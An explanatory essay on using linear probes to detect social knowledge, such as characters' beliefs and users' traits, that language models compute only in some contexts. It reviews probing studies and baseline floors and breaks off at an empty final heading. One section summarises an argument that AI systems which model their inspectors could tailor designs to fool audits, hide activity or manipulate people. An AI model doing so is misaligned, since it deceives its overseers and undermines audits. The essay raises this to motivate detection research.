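# Social knowledge that neural networks compute only in some contexts, and how probing datasets miss it

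## What a probe reads and why the prompt matters

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The intermediate numbers it calculates are its activations, which change with every input. Its weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain in human terms what networks do, often want to know whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. One standard tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that takes in activations and predicts a property that people have labelled in advance.

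Many properties worth looking for are social, meaning that they concern the beliefs, goals, skill or identity of people or other agents, or the model's own part in a conversation. Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "This is the third time I'm asking where my parcel is." Most readers gather that the customer is annoyed without being told. A language model, which is a network that predicts text, may be able to infer this too. But the customer's mood matters for drafting a reply, not for counting the words in the message. If the model works out the mood only when it drafts replies, a researcher who probes it only during word counts will get a false negative, and may conclude that the model cannot tell annoyed customers from calm ones.

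### The linear probe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token and each layer it produces a long list of activations. Call one such list h. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of probe weights, one for each activation. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p is the estimated probability that the property holds. For example, with two activations h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p ≈ 0.82, and the probe outputs the label "annoyed".

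To find w and b, a researcher needs a probing dataset, such as several hundred customer messages, each with a label y that is 1 for annoyed and 0 for calm. The researcher runs every message through the network and records h, then adjusts w and b, but not the network's own weights, to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. That quantity is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The probe's score is its accuracy on messages not used in the fitting. If half of those are annoyed, guessing gets 50%.

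The researcher also has to pick a layer and a readout position, the token at which to take h. The position matters because most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token. If a request to draft a reply comes after the customer's message, it cannot change the activations on the message itself, only those on later tokens.

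*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a well-known success of probing. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes that could read the board from its activations, such as whether there was a black tile on square e4. Correlations are easy to find, as Chalmers notes, and a successful probe does not guarantee that the network represents the thing in question. So the experimenters also changed the activations from the black-tile pattern to the white-tile pattern, and the network's moves shifted to ones that suited a white tile. Such interventions, which usually add a vector to the activations, are called steering.

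Othello is an easy case, though, because the legal moves depend on where the tiles are. A network that picks moves can therefore use the board state at every turn, and the experimenters did not need to search for inputs that would make it track the tiles. A network might not track a customer's mood on every input, so a probing experiment may need inputs chosen to make it do so.

### The floor

Activations begin as a recoding of the words in the input, and a probe can learn to rely on those words. Annoyed customers write "still", "again" and "third time", and they use more exclamation marks. Suppose a crude classifier that counts such words, without using the network, sorts 80% of the messages correctly. Then 80% is the floor against which to judge a probe on this dataset. A probe that scores 81% gives almost no evidence that the network computed anything about the customer, since the words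 alone do nearly as well. A score of 95% would be much stronger evidence.

Each dataset has its own floor, which can create a false difference between contexts. Suppose the word-count prompts contain short, bland messages with a floor of 55%, and the reply prompts contain long rants with a floor of 85%. Probe scores of 55% and 85% would suggest that the network computes mood only when it has to reply, but the whole gap would come from the messages. Using the same messages for both tasks fixes this, but the floor still depends on the crude classifier used to set it. If that classifier uses poorly chosen text features, the floor will be too low and the network will seem to compute more than it does.

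### Models that know little about people

For some purposes, people hope a probe will find nothing. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge safety researchers to put more effort into powerful AI systems that do not model people. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can handle most kinds of intellectual task. Their term "human models" covers learned stand-ins for human preferences, such as a predictor of what people will approve of, and models of other aspects of human thought or behaviour.

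Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. Suppose a system designs the mass transit network for a new city, and people first inspect its designs for some made-up cities and find that they look good. If the system knows only about transit, this is decent evidence that the designs are good, because the system had no way to tailor them to the inspectors. If it also has an accurate model of what inspectors approve of, the audit loses some of its independence, because a design may look good because it suits their judgement, including their blind spots. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who learns from past exam papers: the higher the score climbs, the less it reveals about the student's grasp of the subject.

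They also worry that a good model of human psychology makes it easier to hide activity from people or manipulate them, and that it makes bugs more dangerous. If a programming error flips the sign of a system's objective, the result could be worse if the objective was about human preferences than if it was about puzzles, because the very worst outcomes draw on information about what people care about. They add that a sufficiently faithful model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

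Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard any of this as decisive. Human preferences are the main source of information about which tasks are worth doing, so an AI without that information is hard to put to use. An AI can also develop human models without anyone intending it, since a transit system is for human riders and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. They think an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be significantly less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

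"Less likely" leaves something to check, and probes are a natural way to check it, though the post does not propose them. A transit-design model outputs routes and timetables, so nobody can simply ask it what it has learned about inspectors, but a probe needs only its activations. The same is true of a chess model, whose training games may contain traces of how strong the players were. A false negative is serious here because it could lead us to clear a system that can model its inspectors but had no reason to do so on the inputs in the probing dataset.

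### Context-gated knowledge

Context-gated knowledge is knowledge that a network computes in evoking contexts but not on neutral prompts. An evoking context is an input for which computing a property would help the network produce the right output, and a neutral prompt is one for which it would not. A prompt is neutral only with respect to a particular property. For example, "count the words" is neutral for the customer's mood but not for the length of the message.

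The word "computes" needs some care, because on one natural reading the definition would be empty. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure of how much one variable X reveals about another variable Y, their mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. The difference, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the information Y holds about X. Let x be the input text, h the activations and z the customer's mood. The network calculates h from x, so h cannot hold more information about the mood than the text does: I(h, z) ≤ I(x, z). In the early layers h will hold nearly as much, because the words are still recoverable there. By this measure the network "has" the mood even when it is counting words, in the same sense that a printout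 of the message does.

The important question is whether the network puts the information into a form that its later steps can use. Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman's example is a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and about which inks the printer had in stock. Its owner uses the information about the streets to navigate but doesn't use the information about the inks, so the map represents only the streets. A linear probe tests the first condition. It also gives weak evidence about the second, because the network's next layer, like the probe, starts by taking weighted sums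 of activations and so could pick out the same information. Testing the other two conditions requires steering or a similar intervention.

With this in hand it is possible to separate three situations that all leave a probe with nothing to show.

The property may be undefined on the inputs. For example, a spreadsheet of parcel weights contains no customer who could be annoyed. The probe still returns a probability for every row, because its formula gives a number for any h, but that number is meaningless. Neither the network nor the probe is at fault, but this dataset can't be used to test whether the network represents annoyance.

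In the second situation, any attentive reader could tell the customer's mood from the message, but the network is counting words and doesn't compute a usable representation of the mood. Context-gated knowledge produces this result on neutral prompts, but so does an inability to distinguish annoyed customers from calm ones, and more neutral prompts of the same sort can't separate the two explanations. The same ambiguity arises for false-belief stories, in which a character has missed some event and the network may or may not track what the character still believes.

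The network may also compute the property without the probe detecting it. The researcher may have taken the activations from the wrong layer, or at a token before the mood becomes explicit. The probe may have had too few examples to find the right w. The network may also encode the property nonlinearly. If two activations indicate annoyance when exactly one of them is high, and calm when both are high or both are low, then no choice of w and b classifies every case correctly, though a slightly more complex classifier easily could.

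### Whether uncomputed knowledge is knowledge

A network might know something it has not worked out, much as a person can believe something without thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought. His belief is occurrent while he is having the thought. The rest of the time it is dispositional, meaning he would have the thought if something brought it up. Bartlett (2018) argues in *Occurrent states* that occurrent states are active states and need not be conscious, so we can discuss occurrent states in a network without deciding whether machines are conscious. Chalmers explicitly applies the distinction to neural networks, where occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Since a probe takes only activations, it can find at most an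 occurrent state.

A language model's weights plausibly hold a dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. They hold nothing about the annoyed customer, who wrote this morning, months after the model's training ended. They hold only a way to infer a person's mood from a message. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished these two cases in 1994. *Epistemic presentism* (Palermos, 2018) quotes the passage, in which a dispositional belief is accessible through "a retrieval process that draws on memory", whereas a mere disposition to believe gives access to its content "only through a belief-formation process", such as an inference. By that standard, the word-counting network has a disposition to believe that the customer is annoyed but does not yet have the belief.

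How much this distinction matters is debatable, because it is blurry even for people. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine and fewer than ten, without having stored each of these beliefs separately. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive from their explicit beliefs, and quickness is a matter of degree. In *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, Frise (2018) draws on evidence from cognitive psychology that human memory keeps fragments and rebuilds the content at recall. Frise argues that if believing something requires having a representation of it, then people have no stored beliefs, only dispositions to form them.

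Being disposed to form a correct belief can't always count as knowledge, or everyone would know everything they could find out. Frise discusses Alvin Goldman's example of a train passenger who has woken from a nap and not yet opened his eyes. The passenger is disposed to form many correct beliefs about the landscape merely by looking, but he doesn't have them yet because he lacks the evidence. A network is in the same position if the evoking prompt includes a second, angrier letter from the customer that the neutral prompt leaves out. The probe's failure to find the knowledge on the neutral prompt is then no sign of gating. If the two prompts contain the same message and differ only in the task, the network had the evidence in both cases, and the neutral prompt lacked only an occasion to use it. An experiment on context gating should therefore hold the evidence fixed.

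A disposition can also fail to show when the occasion does arise. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defend the view that a panicking examinee still believes what she learned about the year Queen Elizabeth died, even though her mind has gone blank and she thinks she is guessing when she writes the correct year. Her panic masks the disposition, much as careful packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when something strikes it. Failure on one evoking prompt is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it looks. But the claim that a capacity is masked needs independent support, because otherwise no failure could count against it. In Rose and Schaffer's example, the examinee's correct answer provides that support.

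Palermos defends the opposite extreme, that people believe and know only what is currently active in their minds. On this view, the word-counting network would know nothing about the customer. That may well be right about the word "knowledge", but it makes little difference for Kumar and Garrabrant's purpose, because a transit designer that can work out what its inspectors will overlook as soon as this becomes useful is a risk whether or not it has done so yet. In "context-gated knowledge", "knowledge" therefore means a capacity that the weights hold and the right input activates.

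### How a mixed dataset hides a strong result

Few probing datasets consist of neutral prompts alone. More often a few evoking ones have slipped in, and one might expect these to rescue the result. The arithmetic is discouraging. Say that the floor is exactly 50%, and that a probe for the customer's mood scores 50% on neutral prompts and 95% on evoking ones. If a tenth of the dataset is evoking, the pooled score is

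0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 95% = 54.5%

Whether a pooled score of 54.5% counts as a finding depends on the number of test items, n. If the probe is only guessing, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is how far luck typically moves it from 50%. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the pooled score is 2.8 standard errors above chance. With 200 items, it is about 3.5 points, so the same score is only 1.3 standard errors above chance, and most researchers would report that they found nothing. Even with 1,000 items, someone who sees a reliable 54.5% will probably write that the network encodes the mood weakly, when it encodes it very well on one prompt in ten and not at all on the rest.

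If a fraction f of the items is evoking and the probe's accuracy on those is a, the pooled score lies 2f(a − 0.5)√n standard errors above chance. Halving f therefore quadruples the number of items needed for equally strong evidence. With one evoking prompt in a hundred and 95% accuracy on those prompts, it would take roughly 49,000 items for the score to be two standard errors above chance. The 95% is optimistic if the probe was trained on a mixture with only one evoking prompt in ten, because the other nine in ten training examples would pair a label with activations unrelated to it.

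Scoring the two kinds of prompt separately makes the effect much easier to detect. Of the 200 items, 20 are evoking, and the probe gets 19 of those right, where guessing would get 10. That is 4.0 standard errors above chance, although the same data looked like chance when pooled. The researcher has to decide which prompts are evoking before looking at the scores, because some of the many possible ways to pick 20 items out of 200 will give a high score by luck.

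## Story characters' beliefs before and after a question

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she isn't looking, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. What does Noor think is in the pitcher? The right answer is oat milk, so anyone answering has to keep Noor's belief separate from the facts. Psychologists call this a false-belief task and use it to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend.

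Changing one sentence so that Noor sees the swap makes her belief true without changing what is in the pitcher. Researchers can therefore vary the belief separately from the facts when they probe a model. Noor's belief is also a good candidate for context-gated knowledge, because a language model may have no use for it until someone asks what she thinks or a later sentence in the story depends on it.

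### One statement, two labels

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) took the Noor story and others like it from BigToM, a set of short stories that GPT-4 wrote by filling in templates. They gave the stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion weights. After each story came a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", with no instruction about what to do with it. Each statement has two labels, one for whether it is true as far as Noor knows and one for whether it is true in fact:

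| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

The factual label depends only on whether the statement names the final contents of the pitcher. Noor's label depends on that and on whether she saw the swap, and no weighted sum of those two facts can produce it. To see why, let s be 1 if Noor sees the swap and 0 if she doesn't, and let a be 1 for almond milk and 0 for oat milk. A linear probe outputs "true" when w₁s + w₂a + b is above zero. The top and bottom rows of the table then require

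w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and b > 0,

which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two middle rows require

w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0,

which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. The best rule of this kind gets three of the four rows right, or 75%, and a probe fitted in the usual way to equal numbers of each row ends up guessing. So if a linear probe reads Noor's belief well, the network has probably already combined what she saw with what the statement claims.

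Zhu and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the statement from each attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained a separate probe for each head and each label. Probes on many heads predicted the true state accurately, especially in the middle layers. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but those on one group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

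The model used this information poorly. When Zhu and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers about what a character believed, it was right in 95% of the true-belief stories but only 33% of the false-belief ones. It usually chose the answer that matched the true state. They then steered the model along the direction that their probes associated with false statements that the character believes. This raised the share of stories it answered correctly in both versions from 31% to 58%, while steering along random directions gave 32%.

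### How the prompt affects the two readings

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They again read the residual stream, the activations that every layer adds to, at the last token of the statement. Probes for the true state quickly approached 100% accuracy, with even the smallest model reaching 95%. The character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, with accuracy of about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Further training as a chat assistant improved accuracy a lot in the smaller models, by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B.

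They then varied the prompt in four ways. Compared with the original prompt, the probes' accuracy changed as follows:

| Change to the prompt | Character's belief | True state |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random tokens added to the statement | Generally lower | Stays high |
| A second statement, taken from an unrelated story | Lower in every model | Slightly lower, about 95% |
| A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Generally lower | Stays high |
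| A sentence giving the character's initial belief | Higher | Stays high |

Random tokens and a note about timing don't change what Noor believes, so a robust representation of her belief should persist despite them. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle, while those of the true state are robust.

The last row of the table may reflect an evoking context, since a sentence about what Noor believed at first makes her beliefs relevant. The sentence doesn't reveal the label, because her initial belief is the same whether or not she later sees the swap. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a more ordinary one. Noor's label takes an extra step to work out, which leaves more room for error, and a sentence that states part of the answer makes that step easier.

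Bortoletto and colleagues also checked whether their probes were memorizing accidental patterns in the data, since the largest had 16,385 adjustable numbers. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored at chance, which is evidence against memorization but doesn't show how well a probe could score using only the words of the stories. A probe that relied entirely on those words would also drop to chance, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the words. The four-row design protects better against this problem, because neither the sentence about seeing nor the statement predicts Noor's label by itself.

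Their steering results are stronger evidence that the models can do the task. They computed the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers in a separate set of stories, then added that vector while the model answered new questions. This raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions correctly from 47% to 91%. The model must have supplied the information about who saw what, because a single vector can't contain the answers to dozens of different stories. A vector that pushed the model towards, say, whatever the pitcher held first wouldn't help either, because that answer is wrong in one version of every story.

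Both sets of probing experiments use activations from after the statement, so they can't show whether the network computed Noor's belief while reading about the swap or only once it had a statement to compare with that belief.

### From the story to the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and ran further experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Their stories follow a template. Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. If the question is about Carla and the cup, the 70-billion-weight model goes through four steps:

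1. On the story's tokens, in layers 20 to 34, the network marks each character and object by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the jar is the first object and the cup the second.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the tokens for the drinks hold copies of these marks. "Coffee" now carries the marks for the second character and the second object, along with its own mark as the second drink.
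3. When the question names Carla and the cup, the network copies their marks to the last token of the prompt. Attention compares them with the marks stored at each drink, finds the match at "coffee" and brings back the mark for the second drink. The last token holds this mark in layers 34 to 52.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the network uses that mark to find the second drink in the story and copies the word "coffee" to the last token, ready for output.

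Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The model stores a reference to a piece of information and retrieves the information only when it is needed.

The evidence comes from swapping activations between two runs of the network. Suppose the second run uses a story in which Carla and her cup come first and the cup contains tea. The researchers copy the activations at the last token from this run into the original one. Copying them after layer 56 makes the original run output "tea", so by then the token holds the word itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 makes it output "beer", which neither run would have output alone. The copied activations must therefore have meant "the first drink", which in the original story is Bob's beer.

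Each of these experiments used 80 cases that the model could answer correctly, so they show how it succeeds but don't measure how often. The stories are also very simple, and in the basic version neither character knows what the other has done.

A harder version adds the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which lets a reader infer that Bob knows about the coffee. Up to layer 23, changing the activations on that sentence is enough to change the model's answer about Bob. After layer 31, changing them on the question and answer tokens is enough. Between those layers, the answer changes only if both sets of activations are changed at once. Prakash and colleagues infer that, while processing the question's tokens, the model retrieves something from the sentence about observing, probably Carla's mark. If so, when the network reaches the question, it computes what Bob has learned by watching.

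They suggest that this arrangement is useful because a model processes the story before the question, so it can label the important details and leave the rest for later. The number of possible questions grows quickly. With ten characters and ten objects, there are already 100 beliefs about where each object is, not counting beliefs about other people's beliefs.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared asserted beliefs, which the text states outright ("Anna believes the cup is blue"), with derived beliefs, which the reader must infer. In a typical derived case, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter Carol sees changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about her belief in 99% of cases (200 items). Adding a sentence about who saw what never changed the model's answer about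 an asserted belief.

The models nevertheless represent both kinds of belief along much the same directions in their activations. Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that hold the believed colour, so that copying only those directions from a "red" input into a "blue" one turns the answer red. Directions found with asserted beliefs also controlled the answers about derived beliefs, and the reverse, at 74 to 97% of full strength in models without chat training.

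The same directions also controlled answers about facts. The test prompts gave both a belief and a fact: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Directions trained on questions about Anna's belief also moved the answers about the real colour, and directions trained on the real colour moved the answers about her belief, at 87 to 95% of full strength across Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models. Steele and colleagues describe this as a value slot, which holds a colour without marking whether it is a belief or a fact.

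A different set of directions, at the last token of the question, separates belief from fact. The researchers call it a router. Given only the prompt "The cup is", the models tend to give the real colour, red. The researchers copied in the router directions from another prompt, about someone's belief involving a different object and colour, such as a green bowl. In every case and on every model tested, the answer changed to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup was, rather than green. So these directions select whose version to use but don't specify the colour. Erasing them from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while erasing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

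### Tracking throughout or on demand

On both accounts, the network stores the ingredients of a belief while reading and retrieves what it needs when a question arrives. The rival view is that it updates each character's belief as the story goes along. This is plausible because language models learn to predict every word of a story, not only answers to questions, and many of those words depend on what a character believes. If the next sentence begins "Noor tells the customer that the drink contains", the most likely next word is "oat", and a network that had already worked out her belief would predict it correctly. The Othello network keeps track of the whole board in this way, because every move depends on it. The argument isn't decisive, though, because a network could also perform a lookback in the middle of a story, at the word "contains".

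The two views make different predictions for a probe on the last token of the story, before the question. If the network tracks beliefs continuously, the probe should be able to read what Noor thinks is in the pitcher. If the network retrieves beliefs on demand, the probe should find the facts the belief depends on, such as who poured what and who was watching, but not the belief itself, and accuracy should jump once the question begins. A probe placed after the question can't distinguish the two views, because it should succeed under both.

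For such a test, it would be better to predict which milk Noor thinks is in the pitcher than whether she is mistaken, because the word "not" in "does not see" gives away whether she is mistaken. Half the stories would start with oat milk and half with almond milk. Her belief then depends jointly on the starting milk and on whether she saw the swap, as in the four-row table, and a linear probe can't compute it from those two facts.

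The closest experiment so far involves objects in boxes rather than characters' beliefs. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". Each prompt ended with "Box 1 contains the". They trained one set of probes at the final "the" to predict which box each object was in, and another to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

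In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole arrangement stayed below 30% on objects that the text had mentioned, while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 90%. Chance was about 12% for the first task and 50% for the second, so the raw scores are not directly comparable. After correcting for chance, the whole-arrangement probes covered at most a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score, and the queried-box probes covered about four fifths.

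The final "the" may be the wrong place to test for continuous tracking, because a network might discard information about the other boxes once it's clear which one matters. Tang and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the operation sentences, at the box number, to read what that box held so far. These early probes were much worse at identifying the box's contents than the probes at the final "the", although their accuracy was similar (88% against 89%). Most objects aren't in any given box, so a probe can score well by nearly always answering "absent". Of the objects that the early probes placed in the box, only 13% were there, compared with 57% at the final "the". The early probes also found 29% of the objects that were there, compared with 63%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the early probes found 51% of the objects, and 15% of their placements were right.

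Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the information they need when the query appears. The researchers also found similarly makeshift processing elsewhere. For example, an instruction to remove the jar from Box 2 makes the models less likely to output "jar" for any box. One weakness of the study is that the models did poorly on the task in the format used for probing. CodeLlama-13B listed a box's contents exactly right in less than a quarter of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 26 to 56%, depending on the number of operations. Some of the information may therefore be missing because the models failed to track the contents, not because they compute it only after a question. A model could also, in principle, track people more closely than boxes.

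The best evidence for the rival view comes from a companion paper on the value slot. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts such as one where a cup is really blue but is green in a painting. Each prompt ended with a neutral sentence, such as "Consider the cup", that didn't ask about colour. At the final token of that sentence, a probe read the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, where chance was 25%. Results were similar when the second colour was one that somebody believed in, so in these prompts a probe could read a belief before any question was asked about it.

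This result has two limitations. The text stated these beliefs outright, so the network didn't have to infer them. The network's representation of the colours was also only weakly linked to the object they belonged to. When the prompt described two objects, a probe at the mention of one read that object's colours only seven percentage points better than the other's, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. A network that kept a running record of the cup should do better. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model re-reads the value from its source when it needs the value to answer a query.

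In the paper on beliefs and facts, the same researchers found that a probe at the word "blue" could tell with 100% accuracy whether the sentence was about a belief or about reality. Baseline accuracy is already very high there, because the words "Anna believes" come shortly before. Their swapping experiments showed that the directions controlling the model's answer don't carry this distinction. This is the reverse of a false negative, because the probe easily reads a property at a place where it has little to do with the answer.

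The evidence therefore favours retrieval on demand for beliefs that a reader has to infer, at least in short stories and in models of this generation. At the end of Noor's story, a probe for her belief would probably give a false negative, while a probe for whether she was watching would succeed.

### Beliefs and outdated photographs

A probe that decodes Noor's belief perfectly might still be detecting something unrelated to minds. Her belief is an outdated record of what is in the pitcher, and so is a photograph taken before the swap. To find brain regions that deal with other minds, neuroscientists look for ones that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated pictures, since both kinds of story require the reader to keep old information separate from current facts.

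In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 20 language models from four families. In one of their false-belief stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running, and the question is where he will look first. In a control story, a transit agency delays a bus route by an hour after the schedules have been printed, and the question is what time the printed schedule shows. GPT-5 wrote 100 stories of each kind. The two kinds match in structure but not sentence by sentence, so a model could also tell them apart by subject matter.

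The researchers recorded activations after the question, at the last token before the answer. They selected the units (single positions in a layer's output) whose activations differed most between mental-state stories and controls, at most 1% of all units, and set them to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed an equal number of units that had responded similarly to both.

Switching off the selected units reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks, averaged over all models and several ways of choosing the units. The drop was 0.25 on the scale of the study's statistical model, only 0.06 more than the drop from switching off the comparison units. This suggests that much of the drop came from switching off units of any kind.

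The contrast with photographs is less clear than this summary implies. The mental-state stories covered desires as well as false beliefs, and the controls included plain descriptions of people. With all of these pooled, the selected units mattered more than the comparison units. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, meant to select units that distinguish every kind of mental-state story from every kind of control, including false beliefs from photographs. Under that rule, the selected units had only a marginal advantage. Switching off the selected units also reduced performance on tracking objects in boxes about as much as on reasoning about minds.

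Some overlap with boxes is expected if models handle beliefs with general machinery for keeping track of things. The companion paper on the value slot also supports this idea. It trained a set of directions to control answers in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied them unchanged to beliefs, paintings, memories of the past and other cases. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the original kind of context, the average was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three model families, and the results for beliefs were similar to those for the other cases.

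Researchers with a good probe for false beliefs should therefore test it on outdated records, such as photographs and printed schedules. If the probe decodes the printed bus schedule as easily as it decodes Noor's belief, it has found a representation of information that differs from current reality. The model may well use that representation to reason about people, but the probe's success would not show that the model treats people differently from bus schedules.

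Tsvilodub and colleagues also wrote stories better suited to testing for context gating, because only the question changes between versions of a story. In one story, Nora has 20 euros to divide with Ben and intends to offer him half, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro. Ben frowns and rejects it. One version asks what Ben believes about the offer, and the other asks how much money he now has. Units that responded differently to the two versions did so again on new stories in at least nine out of ten repetitions, and switching them off hurt theory-of-mind performance more than the comparison intervention did.

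The questions use different words, so some of these units may respond only to the word "believes". A probe for the content of the belief would avoid this problem. Ben could learn about the glitch before he replies in half of the stories, and the probe would have to predict whether he thinks Nora is cheating him. If it succeeded after the question about his belief and failed after the question about his money, with the floor equally low for both, that would be good evidence that Ben's belief is context-gated.

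## Who the model is talking to

Only some points in a story require a language model to work out what a character believes, but in a chat the model is always replying to someone. A good reply to "How do I open a bank account?" depends on whether a twelve-year-old or a pensioner is asking. Estimating who the user is therefore helps throughout a chat, so a probe for the user's traits might work without specially chosen prompts.

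In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat, a chat model with 13 billion weights. The probes correctly identified the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status 91 to 98% of the time. The researchers used this work to build a dashboard that shows people what the chatbot has inferred about them and lets them change it.

### Two places to read the user

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with particular traits, to get conversations with known labels. They then trained reading probes and control probes. For a reading probe, they appended "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for gender or another trait) to the conversation and took activations there. For a control probe, they took activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. They also used the control probes' directions for steering.

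The appended sentence is an evoking context, because the next word should be the trait. At the end of the user's message, the trait is only one of many things that could affect the reply. The appended sentence adds no information about the user, so comparing the two scores tests for context gating. The reading probes scored two or three percentage points higher on every trait. At face value, this means the model works out who the user is whether or not the text requires it, and hardly any of this knowledge is context-gated.

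### How much the words give away

That conclusion depends on the floor. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, took the same conversations, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each trait, and trained a classifier that used no language model at all. It counted single words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of two to four characters, giving more weight to the rarer ones. It did about as well as the probes:

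| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Text classifier (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% (97–99) | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% (89–94) | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% (96–98) | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% (95–98) | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the classifier's interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier. A classifier given only the user's messages scored just as well, at 91 to 98%, so the clues are in what the pretend users wrote.

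Garg also proposes a way to express how far a probe gets beyond the floor:

U = (R − F) / (C − F)

R is the probe's score and F is the floor. C is the ceiling, the best score that anything could reach using the whole input. The gap C − F is the headroom, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers. For a numerical property T, such as a city's latitude, all three scores are shares of the variation in T that a prediction accounts for:

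F = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T) and C = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

O is the limited information that defines the floor, such as word counts, and I is the full input. Var(T | O) is the variance left in T once O is known, and E averages it over inputs. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. The true ceiling for the user's traits is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make a positive U smaller.

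For the gender reading probe, the formula gives (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 with Garg's unrounded figures. For the education control probe, Garg gets −1.17. These values of U look dramatic only because the headroom is so small, between 0.02 and 0.08, that a difference of a point or two changes U a lot. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison with the floor here.

Other well-known probes do much better on this measure. One probe for whether a statement is true was trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. It scored 97%, while a text classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 49%, no better than guessing, so U is 0.94. For the Othello network, Garg's floor used a record of who had last placed a disc on each square, ignoring flips. This scored 80%, more than a linear probe for whether the disc was black or white (74%). A linear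 probe beat the floor only when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, scoring 99% against a floor of 81%.

The small headroom also makes it hard to compare the two readout positions for the user's traits. Probes at both positions could be picking up words such as "homework" and "grandchildren", which are equally available at each. A gap of two or three points is then weak evidence of whether the model computes anything extra when a sentence requires information about the user.

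### Why a user model remains possible

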